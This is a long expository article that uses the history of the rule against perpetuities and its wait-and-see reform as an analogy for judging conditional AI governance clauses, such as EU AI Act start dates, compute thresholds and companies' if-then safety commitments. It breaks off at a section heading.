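# Wait-and-see validity for conditional AI governance commitments: judging a clause by later events

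## The rule against perpetuities and the AI clauses compared with it

The rule against perpetuities is a common law rule that limits how far ahead a property owner can decide who will own it next. It applies to conditional gifts, such as money for an unborn grandchild. Such a gift is void unless it is certain, on the day it takes effect, that the condition will either come true or fail within a set period. The period ends twenty-one years after the death of someone alive on that day, and even a far-fetched chance that the condition will be resolved later makes the gift void. In the twentieth century, reformers proposed the milder wait-and-see doctrine, which judges the gift by what actually happens. Many American states also told their courts to rewrite a gift that still fails.

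Rules for artificial intelligence are also often conditional. A law may take effect only when technical standards are ready, and a company may promise to add safeguards if a future model turns out to be dangerous. The rule against perpetuities does not govern such commitments. The comparison is this reference's own analogy, since nobody seems to have applied wait-and-see to AI governance before.

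A few authors have discussed similar ideas. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, urges legislators to pass laws now that would take effect when a stated event occurs, such as mounting job losses. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws on aviation certification to propose that every AI governance document list the events that end its validity, set a review interval that applies even if none of them occurs, and name whoever must start the review. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) mentions perpetuities law, but it is about AI agents that go on acting for their owners after the owners have died.

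### A fund for A and A's children

Suppose T dies and leaves a fund in trust "to A for life, then to A's children who reach 25". A trustee holds the money, pays the income to A for life, and then divides the capital among the children who qualify. *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) lists this gift among the classic examples of gifts that the rule invalidates. Suppose also that A is forty when T dies and has one daughter, aged ten.

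A can enjoy the income immediately. The daughter has a future interest, which is a present right to property that gives possession or enjoyment only later, often only if some event happens. The right is "present" because she owns it from the day T dies, even though she may never receive the property.

The daughter's interest vests when it belongs to an identified person and no longer depends on an unmet condition, which happens on her twenty-fifth birthday. If A is still alive then, she has to wait for the money, but the share is hers, and if she dies before A it passes under her own will. The rule concerns only when the interest vests, not when it is paid. Lynn, in *Perpetuities Literacy for the 21st Century* (1989), calls "vest" "one of the most intractable abstractions in the law of property", and gifts to a group make it harder still. The size of the daughter's share depends on how many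 brothers and sisters she ends up with, so under the rule a gift to a class of people has not vested until the final number of sharers is fixed.

The third term is the measuring life, a person alive when the interest is created whose death determines when the permitted period ends. For T's fund, the natural measuring life is A, because A can have no more children after A dies. A measuring life need not receive anything under the will or even be mentioned in it. Lynn points out that if a man leaves land to those of his grandchildren who reach 21, his own children will serve as measuring lives, because every grandchild must be born to one of them.

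English law is stricter about whose lives count. Watt (2016), in *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, explains that the only relevant lives are those of people to whom the document refers, expressly or by implication. It is also looser, because those people may be complete strangers. One testator postponed a gift until twenty years after the death of the last of Queen Victoria's descendants living when he died. Another chose everyone in the world alive at his death, and his gift failed for uncertainty. Watt also records an unsuccessful attempt to use animals' lives in an Irish case of 1932.

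### Why the gift is void on the day T dies

The best-known statement of the rule comes from the American lawyer John Chipman Gray, whose treatise on it was first published in 1886. Gray wrote that "No interest is good unless it must vest, if at all," before twenty-one years have passed since the death of someone who was alive when the interest arose. Lynn reports that both students and practising lawyers find Gray's sentence elliptical. "Must" means that the probability of vesting in time is irrelevant, and "if at all" means that a gift may fail on its own terms without breaking the rule, provided it fails within the same period.

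The test requires identifying a person, or a closed group of people, alive when the interest is created, and proving that in every possible future it will be clear within twenty-one years of the last death among them who takes the property or that nobody does. If there is no such person or group, the interest is void from the start.

For T's fund the search fails, in four steps:

1. The interest arises when T dies, because a will takes effect at death. Of the people whose lives bear on the gift, A and the ten-year-old daughter are then alive.
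2. A may have another child later. Evidence that this is unlikely does not help, since courts applying the rule have assumed that a woman of sixty might still give birth. The later child was not alive when T died, and so cannot be a measuring life.
3. A and the daughter might both die while the new child is under four. Take a child of one. The twenty-one years run out when that child is 22, and the share cannot vest until the child is 25, which is three years too late.
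4. The law treats a gift to a class as a unit. Because one possible child's share might vest too late, every share is void, including the daughter's.

A keeps the income for life, and the capital then goes back to T's estate. This happens even if A never has a second child. The daughter's share would have been valid on its own, because she can only reach 25 within her own lifetime. Watt gives the modern parallel of a fund for all of a settlor's nieces who qualify as barristers. It fails for all of them, even if one is already a barrister, because a niece born next year might qualify too late.

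Small changes would have saved T's gift. If T had written 21 instead of 25, each child of A would have reached the required age, or died, within twenty-one years of A's death. If A had died before T, the original wording would have worked, since all of A's children would have been alive when T died and could have served as their own measuring lives. So courts applying the common law rule did consider facts, but only those in existence by the day the interest arose.

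### What the rule protects and what it ignores

One purpose of the rule is to keep property saleable. Few people will buy land that may turn out, decades later, to belong to someone not yet born, so a deadline for settling who owns it keeps the land on the market. Courts have also applied the rule beyond family gifts. Lynn cites 1988 decisions in Kentucky and Maryland holding that rights of first refusal, which are common in land deals, broke the rule.

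The other purpose is to limit control by the dead, and it explains the strange length of the period. In Dukeminier and Krier's account, heads of English landed families wanted to protect the estate from incompetent sons, and the judges thought this reasonable up to a point, because a father could assess the relatives he knew but not descendants still unborn. The judges therefore let his wishes govern until everyone alive in his time had died, and later added the childhood of the next generation. They took about 150 years to settle on lives in being plus twenty-one years.

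The judges limited how far a person's instructions could reach based on what that person was in a position to know. That reasoning applies to AI better than the number does. A legislature writing a rule for AI models knows the current models but has to guess about those that will exist in five years.

The rule tests only whether an interest may vest too late, so a foolish gift passes as easily as a wise one. An AI clause could likewise be certain to take effect next year and still do no good. Passing the test also does not guarantee that the beneficiary will receive anything. As Lynn puts it, "Conformity to the Rule does not assure vesting." Watt gives the example of a gift to Sarah if she qualifies as a doctor before she is 30. The gift raises no perpetuities problem, but Sarah gets nothing if she turns 30 without qualifying. Nor does the rule directly limit how long a trust may last, because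 a trust can outlast the period if every interest under it vests in time. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* presents the rule as a cap on trusts, which is a common but loose description.

### Five kinds of AI clause

Most of the AI provisions compared with the rule against perpetuities are conditional clauses, whose duties begin, change or end when a stated event occurs. The event, or the measurement that reveals it, is called the trigger.

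A conditional start date is the simplest case. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as certain tools for biometric identification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those duties until supporting measures such as technical standards were available. Under the proposal, which the Council of the EU published, the duties would start six or twelve months after a Commission decision confirming that the measures were available, depending on the type of system. They would start no later than 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for the other. These are backstop dates, fixed dates on which a clause takes effect even if its trigger has not occurred. Because the legislature preferred certainty, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dropped the trigger and made the two backstops the ordinary start dates, so the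 enacted clause is delayed but no longer conditional.

Under a numerical threshold, duties apply once a measurement passes a stated figure. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This presumption leads to further duties.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date, or when a set event occurs, unless someone renews it. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust parts of the law on its own for five years at a time. This is a weak sunset clause because the power renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before the five years end.

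Treaties often take effect only once certain conditions are met. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a convention on AI that enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's member states. The Dutch government's treaty register entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so no member state had yet ratified the convention.

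The last clause is the company's if-then promise. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the general form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or further development if they are not ready. In the primer's example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must not offer it to consumers in any way that lets them easily get that help.

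### What "validity" means for each

For T's fund, validity means legal force, so a court will not enforce the daughter's interest if it is void. Validity means the same for a clause in an AI law, though legal force arrives in stages there. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main high-risk duties bind nobody before December 2027. In the meantime, those duties are valid but not yet due.

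A threshold also remains law until someone changes it, even if it stops making sense. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, many more models than lawmakers intended have crossed one such threshold or soon will, and computing power may be a poor proxy for the harms at issue. That is a serious criticism, but it doesn't make the threshold legally invalid. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* uses "validity" in a wider sense, close to an engineer's, in which a document stops being valid when the circumstances behind its claims have changed. A property lawyer would consider such a rule outdated but still enforceable.

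Under a sunset clause, legal force ends by the clause's own terms, much as Sarah's gift ends on her thirtieth birthday. Actions officials took before then may remain valid. If Parliament or the Council revokes the Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act, measures already in force under those powers stay valid.

A treaty short of its required ratifications is neither void nor binding. The Council of Europe's convention sets no deadline for the fifth ratification, so it could in principle remain in that state for decades. Gray's rule barred this kind of open-ended uncertainty for property interests.

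Company promises need a different sense of "validity", because many of them never had legal force. Skladany observes that if-then commitments carry no penalties and leave each company to decide what is sufficient. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, finds that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and that pressure from rivals weakens them. A voluntary promise is therefore valid if the company would still hold back a model because of it. This is harder to establish than legal force, and a promise can lose this validity without any announcement.

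Putting the promise into a contract may not make it enforceable in practice. *England & Wales & Windfalls* examines such an agreement between an AI developer and a counterparty under English law. The concern is that damages would probably not compensate the counterparty for a breach, and that in many situations no other remedy would be available. The contract could be valid in the property lawyer's sense and still be "practically unenforceable", which would leave its validity doubtful in the only sense that applies to a voluntary promise.

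## Testing a clause by actual events instead of possible ones

The possibilities test judges a clause at signing by everything that could happen afterwards, however unlikely. T's gift to A's children fails this test because parents of small children sometimes die. The test also defeats gifts because of events that almost never happen. W. Barton Leach, a Harvard law professor who campaigned against the test from 1952, named the two most famous examples.

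In the "fertile octogenarian" case, T leaves a fund that pays income to A, who is seventy, for life, and then to A's children for their lives. The capital then goes to A's grandchildren who are still living. A has two adult children, and everyone expects the trustee to divide the capital when the last survivor of A and these two children dies. That would be in time, because all three were alive when T died. But the law conclusively presumes that A can have another child. That child could outlive everyone alive at T's death by more than twenty-one years, so the grandchildren's gift is void. Waggoner (1986), in *The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities*, points out that an adopted child would create the same problem.

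In the "unborn widow" case, T leaves the income to A for life, then to A's widow for life, and then the capital to A's descendants living at her death. A's wife was alive when T died, but "A's widow" means whoever is married to A when A dies. A might remarry, and the new wife might have been born after T's death. She could outlive A by more than twenty-one years, so the gift to the descendants is void.

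Commercial agreements had the same problem. In 1958 a California appeal court struck down a ten-year lease of a civic auditorium that was to begin "when the auditorium shall be completed", even though the city had promised to build promptly. Leach, in *Perpetuities Legislation* (1960), complained that the decision cast doubt on dozens of shopping-centre leases. The state's supreme court upheld a similar lease in 1963. Lynn, in *Perpetuities Reform* (1965), explains that the judges relied on contract law, which required the landlord to finish the building within a reasonable time, a period shorter than twenty-one years. A lease that starts when a building is ready has the same form as an AI duty that starts when technical standards are ready.

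### The same gifts under wait-and-see

Wait-and-see postpones judgment on a doubtful gift. In its simple form, which Lynn describes as a small variation on Gray's sentence, an interest is good if it "vests" in time, whereas Gray required that it "must vest" in time.

The wait-and-see test saves the gift to the fertile octogenarian's grandchildren if A has no more children, because the capital then passes at the death of someone who was alive when T died. It also saves the gift to A's descendants if A's widow turns out to be someone who was alive at T's death, such as the wife A already had.

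In the running example, suppose A has a son two years after T's death and dies at sixty. The daughter is thirty, past the required age of 25. The son is eighteen, so he will either reach 25 or die within the next seven years. The gift is therefore valid. It would also be valid for any family in which all of A's children were over four when A died, since each of them would reach 25, or die, less than twenty-one years later.

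The gift can still fail under wait-and-see. Suppose A had no children when T died, later had one, and died when that child was two. The child will be 23, not 25, when the twenty-one years run out. The example assumes A was childless when T died because, under some statutes, the life of a daughter already born would also count, which would extend the waiting period. A court with power to reform the gift might still help the child.

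### From Pennsylvania to the Restatement

Pennsylvania passed the first wait-and-see statute in 1947, on the advice of a committee of nine judges and twenty-two lawyers. Under its main provision, the court waits until the common law period ends. Then, "as measured by actual rather than possible events, any interest not then vested" is void.

Leach did not help draft it and was not yet a reformer. Dukeminier and Krier quote Leach calling the rule "the sanctum sanctorum of the law" in 1951 and a "technicality-ridden legal nightmare" a year later. Between those two statements, Leach had agreed to write about perpetuities for a new treatise and wanted to do more than condense Gray. Leach had also taken up wait-and-see in lectures at Oxford, as a provocation to keep the students awake.

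Leach's 1952 attack appeared in the *Harvard Law Review*. Some of his opponents doubted that the problem was large enough to need a statute. Philip Mechem, a law professor in Pennsylvania, estimated the damage at no more than three or four gifts a year across the United States. Leach replied that counting reported appeals misses most of the damage, because families settle. One Boston lawyer told him that the firm had handled perhaps fifty estates with perpetuities problems since the Second World War, only one of which had led to an appeal decision.

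Leach's best example was *Sears v. Coolidge*, a Massachusetts case about a trust created in 1913. Several members of the family knew of a possible defect for years, but nobody wanted to sue. When the trust was due to end in 1951, a trustee or other fiduciary raised it. The argument was that a widower of 81, whose two daughters were 59 and 55, might have had more grandchildren. The appeals court upheld the gift, but only after six lawyers had argued the case on a 229-page record and 417 pages of briefs. One anonymous lawyer and one lawsuit are weak evidence of a national problem, though they show why Mechem's count was too low.

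In *Merchants National Bank v. Curtis* (1953), a court adopted wait-and-see without a statute. A New Hampshire woman had left a fund in trust that would go to the families of her brothers and sisters if her own line died out. Her granddaughter Margaret outlived her, and no other grandchild was born later. When Margaret died, some claimants argued that the gift had always been void, because a later grandchild could have been born and could have outlived Margaret. Chief Justice Kenison saw no reason to "consider only what might have been and completely ignore what was". The court upheld the gift because it had vested at the death of Margaret, who was alive when the will took effect.

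*Curtis* is a less clear-cut precedent than its reputation suggests, because the court had an alternative ground, as Campbell's case note from the time, *Future Interests*, records. The court could read the will as setting two separate conditions, one of which was bound to be settled within the time allowed. Courts already waited in such cases to see which condition occurred. When a trust gave someone the power to choose the beneficiaries, they also took what Kenison called a "second look", judging the choice on the facts at the time it was made. Leach argued from this that the new statutes mostly extended an existing practice to the minority of trusts without such powers.

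England followed with the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 1964*, eight years after a committee of judges, practising lawyers and professors recommended wait-and-see. The Act also addressed the fertile octogenarian problem. A court must presume that a woman over 55 cannot have a child, and it may hear evidence about whether a particular living person can. If a child is born after all, the High Court can restore the people affected, as far as is just, to the position they would otherwise have held. English judges can therefore uphold some gifts at the outset, on evidence that the common law would have refused to hear.

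By Leach's death in 1971, twelve American states had some form of wait-and-see. Later that decade it was taken up by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. James Casner, Leach's Harvard colleague and the drafter of the Restatement (Second) of Property, put wait-and-see at the front of the project. Richard Powell, who had drafted the first Restatement, came out of retirement at 88 to oppose it. Casner won in 1979, after debate at two annual meetings. Courts don't have to follow a Restatement, but they can be persuaded by it. Waggoner cites a 1985 decision in which Alaska's supreme court relied on the Restatement to adopt wait-and-see as the state's common law. In 1986 came the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities, a model statute that replaced measuring lives with a flat ninety-year wait.

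### How long the court keeps looking

Under limited wait-and-see, a court looks at the facts once, when the life estate ends. (A life estate is a right to property or its income for life, like A's.) Massachusetts adopted this version first, Connecticut and Maine copied it, and popular summaries of wait-and-see often describe it. Under full wait-and-see, as in Pennsylvania and Vermont, the court can wait until the whole perpetuities period has run out, which may be twenty-one years after the life estate ends.

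The limited version keeps the possibilities test but applies it when A dies. The court then asks whether the gift is certain to vest or fail in time. If that is still uncertain, the gift is void.

The UK government's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009) illustrate the difference with an example. X leaves property to the first child of A to become a doctor. Suppose A has the income for life, and A's only child, born after X died, is a medical student when A dies. Under the limited version the gift is void, because the student might take thirty years to qualify. Under the full version the court waits, and the gift is valid if the student qualifies within twenty-one years.

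The table applies each approach to this gift and the earlier ones. It leaves aside any power to rewrite a gift that fails.

| What happens | Possibilities test | Limited wait-and-see | Full wait-and-see |
|---|---|---|---|
| T's fund: A's children are all over four when A dies | Void | Valid | Valid |
| T's fund: A's only child, born after T's death, is two when A dies | Void | Void | Void |
| Widow's trust: the widow was alive when T died | Void | Valid | Valid |
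| Widow's trust: the widow was born after T's death and dies ten years after A | Void | Void | Valid |
| Doctor gift: the child, born after X's death, qualifies five years after A dies | Void | Void | Valid |

Leach, who helped draft the Massachusetts statute, admitted that it left gaps but thought it would cover most cases. Its advantage is that the people waiting for the property learn at A's death whether their interests are valid, while full wait-and-see can leave them uncertain for another two decades.

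### Valid at once, suspended, or void at the end

Waggoner divides the common law rule into a validating side, which approves interests certain to vest or fail in time, and an invalidating side, which strikes down the rest. Wait-and-see reforms kept the validating side, so a gift that would have passed the old test is still valid from the first day, and a lawyer who drafted safely before the reform can keep using the same forms. Watt likewise explains that English courts apply the 1964 Act's waiting period only if the gift would be void at common law.

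A gift that fails the old test is suspended, and it becomes valid if it vests during the waiting period. It can also end on its own terms, as when the only possible beneficiary dies before qualifying, which leaves no question of validity. If it is still unresolved when the period ends, it is void or, in states that allow reform, a court rewrites it.

Statutes differ on whether a court must wait until the period ends once the outcome is clear. Under the English Act, the waiting ends as soon as it is established that the gift can vest only after the period. For the child who was two when A died, that happens on the day of A's death. (The Act would then save this particular gift by lowering the required age.) Read literally, Pennsylvania's statute makes the gift void only twenty-one years after A's death. Leach thought the Pennsylvania courts would not wait, and sketched an opinion for a similar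 gift in which the judges distribute the capital immediately. Lynn agreed that waiting for a certain failure would be "absurd" unless there was a persuasive reason to wait. In Lynn's example, the gift is to A's first child to reach 25, and A is childless and unable to have children. That inability is an actual fact, so a court could declare the gift void on the day the testator dies.

The same distinction applies to the AI clauses described earlier. The European Commission's proposed start for high-risk duties had backstop dates, which made it certain that the duties would apply by a known day, so a property lawyer would call the clause valid from the outset. The Council of Europe's convention on AI sets no deadline for ratification, so it resembles a suspended gift with no limit on the waiting period.

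### Using the property during the wait

While the validity of T's gift is undecided, most of the trust runs normally. A receives the income, because the doubt concerns only who takes the capital later. The trustee can sell the investments and buy others. Under the English Act, the rule against perpetuities does not affect trustees' powers to sell, lease or manage property, or their right to reasonable pay.

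The trustee may also have power to pay the children part of the capital early, perhaps for education, which English lawyers call an advancement. A cautious trustee might refuse if the gift could later turn out to be void. The 1964 Act removes that worry by requiring everyone to treat a doubtful gift as valid until its failure is established. Advancements and income already paid remain valid even if the gift then fails.

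A's children take the capital if the gift is good, and T's heirs or other fallback beneficiaries take it if the gift is void, so both groups have an interest in what the trustee does with it. According to Leach, both can take part when the trustee presents accounts to a court, and both can ask the court to protect the fund or remove the trustee. Leach also considered a child who reaches 25 after the life estate has ended but while more siblings might still be born. The court could pay that child at once and ask for a bond, in case the birth of another sibling reduced the child's share.

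The children can also sell their chances. In *Curtis*, several relatives had sold their interests in 1914, decades before anyone knew who would inherit. The court held that the buyer acquired what each seller had, a right that depended on the seller outliving Margaret. The sellers from one branch of the family all outlived her, so the buyer's successors took that branch's fifth of the fund. Sellers from two other branches died before her, so the buyer's successors took nothing from those sales.

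Anyone who doesn't want to live with the uncertainty may be able to get an earlier ruling. Victoria's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 1968*, an Australian statute, has a wait-and-see rule but also lets people ask the court to declare whether a gift is valid.

These rules make the wait tolerable because they settle who may act, and on what assumption, before anyone knows whether the gift is valid. No general statute does this for AI commitments, so each conditional clause has to specify which duties apply while its condition is in doubt.

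### Simes's objections

Lewis Simes of the University of Michigan, a leading authority on future interests, answered Leach's 1952 attack in *Is the Rule Against Perpetuities Doomed?* (Simes, 1953). He pointed out that legislatures had recently been moving the other way, with six states returning to the common law rule since 1930. He agreed that the rule needed repair but made three objections to wait-and-see.

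Simes first asked whose lives should measure the waiting period. The common law rule doesn't identify them, because a court needs to wait only when no one's life proves at the outset that the gift will vest or fail in time. Simes feared that a beneficiary could wait until the gift vested, then search an old New York telephone directory for someone who had been alive at the start and had died recently enough to make the gift valid. Mechem asked whether a testator's gardener would count as a measuring life if the will mentioned the hedges.

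Leach called such suggestions frivolous and said courts would use only lives reasonably related to the gift. For a gift to the widow for life and then to a brother's children who reach 25, the relevant lives would be those of the widow and the brother. If no life was relevant, courts would wait twenty-one years. Kentucky's 1960 statute set a similar limit, requiring a "causal relationship" between the life and the vesting or failure of the interest.

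Simes had found a real drafting problem, though courts may have coped with it. Dukeminier and Krier conclude that the relevant lives can be found "rather easily" and that the objection came to little, but they themselves describe the Restatement's list of measuring lives as unworkable. Waggoner, whose committee drafted the Uniform Act, abandoned measuring lives partly because they were hard to define in a statute and to trace.

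The next objection was that title, the ability to show who owns what, would be uncertain because nobody would know for years whether an interest was valid. Simes added that a dishonest trustee could conspire with A to steal the capital, since neither the children nor the fallback beneficiaries could prove they had an interest to protect. Leach found no legal authority for this and cited Massachusetts decisions that let people with even slight contingent interests take part.

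Waggoner answers more generally that the daughter's share in T's fund was already uncertain, because it depended on her reaching 25. Wait-and-see adds only the condition that she do so before a deadline, which creates no more uncertainty than if T had written the deadline into the will. This answer works only if the deadline is easy to determine, so it depends on settling who the measuring lives are.

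Dukeminier and Krier report that in fifty years no practical difficulty had arisen in applying wait-and-see to trusts. That record covers only trusts, where a trustee can sell the assets whatever happens to the gift. Land held directly by a life tenant is harder to deal in while ownership is unsettled, because no trustee can sell it. Leach shared that concern and wanted the law to let the life tenant sell the land, with the future interests transferred to the proceeds.

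Simes also believed that wait-and-see would increase control by the dead. If states generally adopted it, the common law rule as lawyers knew it would "cease to exist". Leach replied that a competent lawyer could have legally achieved the intended result of every failed gift of the century with better drafting. Wait-and-see merely gave the clients of ordinary lawyers what the clients of specialists already had. In thirty-five years of practice, Leach had never met a client who wanted to exceed the permitted period.

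Dukeminier and Krier call this objection "prescient". By 2003, as predicted, at least seventeen American jurisdictions had abolished the rule for perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts. Dukeminier and Krier identify a federal tax on transfers that skip a generation as the main cause, but they think wait-and-see contributed indirectly. The ninety-year wait replaced a principle about the people a donor could know with a number, which legislators then found easy to raise. Florida raised it to 360 years. Lawyers also had less reason to keep the rule, because no court would strike down a gift for almost a century.

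Fetters (1975), in *Perpetuities*, later opposed wait-and-see in every form and thought that both sides had missed the main question. Fetters noticed that Leach and Simes largely agreed on what the rule was for. They thought it struck a fair balance between one generation's wish to control its property and the next generation's wish to do the same. Fetters imagines a debate in which a Kentucky senator asks why the law should protect rich families from their own ancestors. The senator says the legislature should abolish the rule if it lets harmful trusts through and strikes down reasonable ones. The argument shows that a legislature should know what a time limit protects before deciding how long to wait for events, but it doesn't show that waiting is worse than the possibilities test.

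### Later facts in contract law

Two contract rules in the United States also let courts consider what happened after signing. The first concerns liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance that a party will pay for breaking the contract. Courts refuse to enforce the sum if it is a penalty. Section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every state, requires the amount to be reasonable in light of the "anticipated or actual harm", among other factors.

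The word "or" means that either the expected loss or the actual loss can justify the clause. Suppose a seller agrees to pay $50,000 if a machine arrives late, when both sides expect a delay to cost the buyer about $5,000. The figure looks excessive as a forecast, but if the delay then costs the buyer $48,000, the actual loss can justify it. Like wait-and-see, the section allows later events to save a clause that looked unreasonable at the start. It needs no waiting period, because nobody has to decide whether the clause is valid until someone breaks the contract.

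Later events can also make a fair agreement unenforceable, as can happen with premarital agreements, in which couples settle what each will receive if they divorce. Under the Uniform Premarital Agreement Act of 1983, a model law that many states have adopted, courts mainly consider whether the agreement was unconscionable, or grossly unfair, when the couple signed it. Courts in some states also consider the facts at divorce. In Connecticut, a court may refuse to enforce an agreement that was unconscionable at signing or has become so by the time one spouse tries to enforce it. A couple might sign a fair agreement while both are working, and a judge might reject it twenty years later because one of them has become seriously ill.

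Under wait-and-see, later events can validate a gift that the old test would have struck down, but they cannot invalidate one that was valid from the start. The Connecticut rule differs because later events can make an agreement unenforceable even if it was fair when the couple signed it. A company's promise to keep a safeguard unless its rivals drop theirs is closer to the Connecticut rule, because the promise binds from the first day and later events can release the company.

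## How long to wait before judging

Wait-and-see needs a rule for when the waiting ends. The common law had no rule for whose lives should measure the wait, as Simes had objected. The reformers had to choose those lives, and they disagreed for decades about how to do it.

### Whose lives count

Jesse Dukeminier, Krier's co-author, long advocated the "causal relationship" test that Kentucky had enacted. Under this test, the measuring lives are the people alive at the start who can affect whether or when the interest vests. In T's fund, A counts because A can have more children. Dukeminier would also have counted the daughter, because he read the test as automatically including the beneficiaries of a doubtful gift. Not everyone accepted that reading. He thought the test matched the length of the wait to each gift, because it left out anyone whose life had no bearing on the outcome.

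The Restatement (Second) used a fixed list instead. The list included the giver, the beneficiaries, the beneficiaries' parents and grandparents, and sometimes a person with the power to choose who receives the property. Everyone on the list who was alive when the interest arose was a measuring life. For T's fund, that adds the daughter's other parent and any surviving grandparents, whether or not they could influence the gift.

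Dukeminier and Krier call this list "unprincipled" and "full of holes", and Dukeminier had earlier devoted about twenty pages of an article to its ambiguities. He also complained that a longer list meant a longer wait. Waggoner conceded the ambiguities but did not accept that the longer list meant a longer wait. The wait depends on when the last survivor dies. That person is usually the youngest in the group, and the people the Restatement added were mostly old.

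Waggoner (1985), in *A Rejoinder by Professor Waggoner*, doubted the causal test. He used a sample gift to argue that Dukeminier's one-sentence statute was not "a responsible way of identifying the measuring lives". If specialists could not agree on who "can affect" vesting, judges would have to decide case by case, perhaps before the waiting period began.

Both methods were also expensive to apply. Someone alive at the start might become a measuring life later by marrying into the family or inheriting a share, and might stop being one after a divorce or a sale. Anyone challenging the trust would have to track everyone in this changing group for decades to learn who died last. Waggoner feared that some trusts would outlast the legal limit because nobody thought the research worth paying for.

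Waggoner tested Dukeminier's remaining claim, that the causal test fitted each gift, on a trust that pays income to G's children and then to G's grandchildren, with the capital going to the grandchildren who reach 30. He worked out the result for four invented families. In each, G dies at 75 and every couple has two children. The families differ only in how old the parents are when their children are born.

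| Parents' ages at the births of their two children | Years from G's death until the youngest grandchild is 30 | Waiting period under the causal test, in years | Years left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 25 | 5 | 72 | 67 |
| 25 and 30 | 15 | 82 | 67 |
| 30 and 35 | 25 | 92 | 67 |
| 35 and 40 | 35 | 96 | 61 |

In every family, the wait lasts more than sixty years longer than the gift needs. Measuring lives provide a margin of safety rather than a natural stopping point, and they can also remove that margin for irrelevant reasons, as when A dies young and leaves a small child.

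Few legislatures adopted either method. *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts* (Waggoner, 2014) reports that only Iowa enacted anything close to the Restatement's list, and that the few states with causal-relationship statutes have all repealed them.

### Where ninety years came from

The committee that drafted the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities began work in 1984, and its summer 1985 draft still included measuring lives. The final Act of 1986 dropped them from the waiting period. Under the Act, an interest is valid if it is certain from the outset to satisfy the common law rule, or if it actually vests or ends within ninety years.

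The committee wanted a number close to the average wait that real measuring lives would have produced. Waggoner gives the calculation:

1. The length of the wait normally depends on the youngest measuring life. In a family trust, that is likely to be the giver's youngest living descendant.
2. The committee used the four invented families and assumed that the giver died between 60 and 90, as 73 per cent of people did. On average, the youngest descendant was then about six years old.
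3. Census figures gave a six-year-old another 69.6 years of life. The committee used 69, so that the total would be a multiple of five.
4. Adding the traditional twenty-one years gives 69 + 21 = 90.

The life expectancy is reliable, but the age of six is less certain because it comes from model families rather than records of actual trusts. Dukeminier suggested using the families in reported perpetuities cases instead. Waggoner replied that few violations reach an appeal court and that the children's ages rarely appear in the judgments. He admitted his method was not accurate "to the nth degree" but thought it good enough for a margin of safety.

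Dukeminier suspected that the number came from a trick that Leach had condemned. A lawyer who wanted the longest possible trust could name a dozen healthy newborns from long-lived families as measuring lives. Dukeminier charged that the Act gave everyone the benefit of this trick. Waggoner denied it and calculated that the trick would produce a wait of 113 years. A single newborn at the time could expect to live 75 years, but the longest-lived of twelve would reach about 92, and the rule allows another 21 years after the last measuring life ends.

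He gave a similar answer to the charge that the Act extended control by the dead by about half. If that were true, the traditional wait would have averaged sixty years, and the youngest measuring life would have been 38, with 39 years left to live. But a person of 38 is more likely to be the parent of the youngest measuring life.

Waggoner's arithmetic is more convincing than Dukeminier's. Dukeminier's stronger argument was that lawyers had not been writing trusts to last ninety years, and some might start once a statute mentioned the figure. Dukeminier and Krier cite a casebook that expected the Act to become "a planning doctrine", whereas earlier versions of wait-and-see had mainly rescued mistakes.

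The flat period gives an ordinary family plenty of time. It would save the gift to the child who was two when A died, which fails if the wait is measured by A's life. If A was 40 when T died and lived to 60, that child turns 25 43 years after T's death, which is 47 years before the flat period ends.

### "A number and not a principle"

Measuring lives were cumbersome, but they kept the limit close to what a giver could know. Arthur Hobhouse, a Victorian critic of control by the dead, drew the line between what a giver "knows and sees" and what he cannot. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, adds that circumstances change in ways no giver can anticipate, and quotes the historian Brian Simpson's phrase "the range of reasonable foresight".

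The judges first asked only whether a gift tied up property for an "inconveniently long" time, and they kept deciding that it did not. *Measuring Lives Under Wait-and-See Versions of the Rule Against Perpetuities* (Nadler, 1982) lists the periods they allowed, which grew from a single life to twenty-eight lives plus twenty years. So a period tied to lives can also grow, although this one held in most places for about 150 years after a final decision fixed the limit in 1833.

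Waggoner believed that ninety years respected Hobhouse's boundary because on average it covered the youngest descendant the giver had met. Dukeminier and Krier answer that even if the two periods are equally long, ninety is "on its face a number and not a principle". A legislator who wants to extend control to people not yet born when the giver dies has to explain why the giver should decide for them, but can change ninety to a hundred without explaining that.

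Later laws set longer periods. England's 2009 Act set 125 years. The Law Commission, an official body, had recommended that figure in 1998 because it was probably the longest period a lawyer could already obtain by naming royal descendants as measuring lives. Washington State adopted 150 years for trusts in 2001. Adam Hirsch, a law professor in Florida, told Dukeminier that before Florida chose 360 years, the banks had wanted outright repeal, and that at one point there was talk of a thousand years, for what promoters would call "Millennial Trusts". Hirsch could not confirm a story that legislators had multiplied ninety by four, but he was sure the number was arbitrary. Wyoming allowed a thousand years for property other than land in trusts created after 1 July 2003.

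Other states removed the limit for trusts. The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free—Forever* counts 28 states that let trusts last indefinitely or nearly so.

### The part played by the tax

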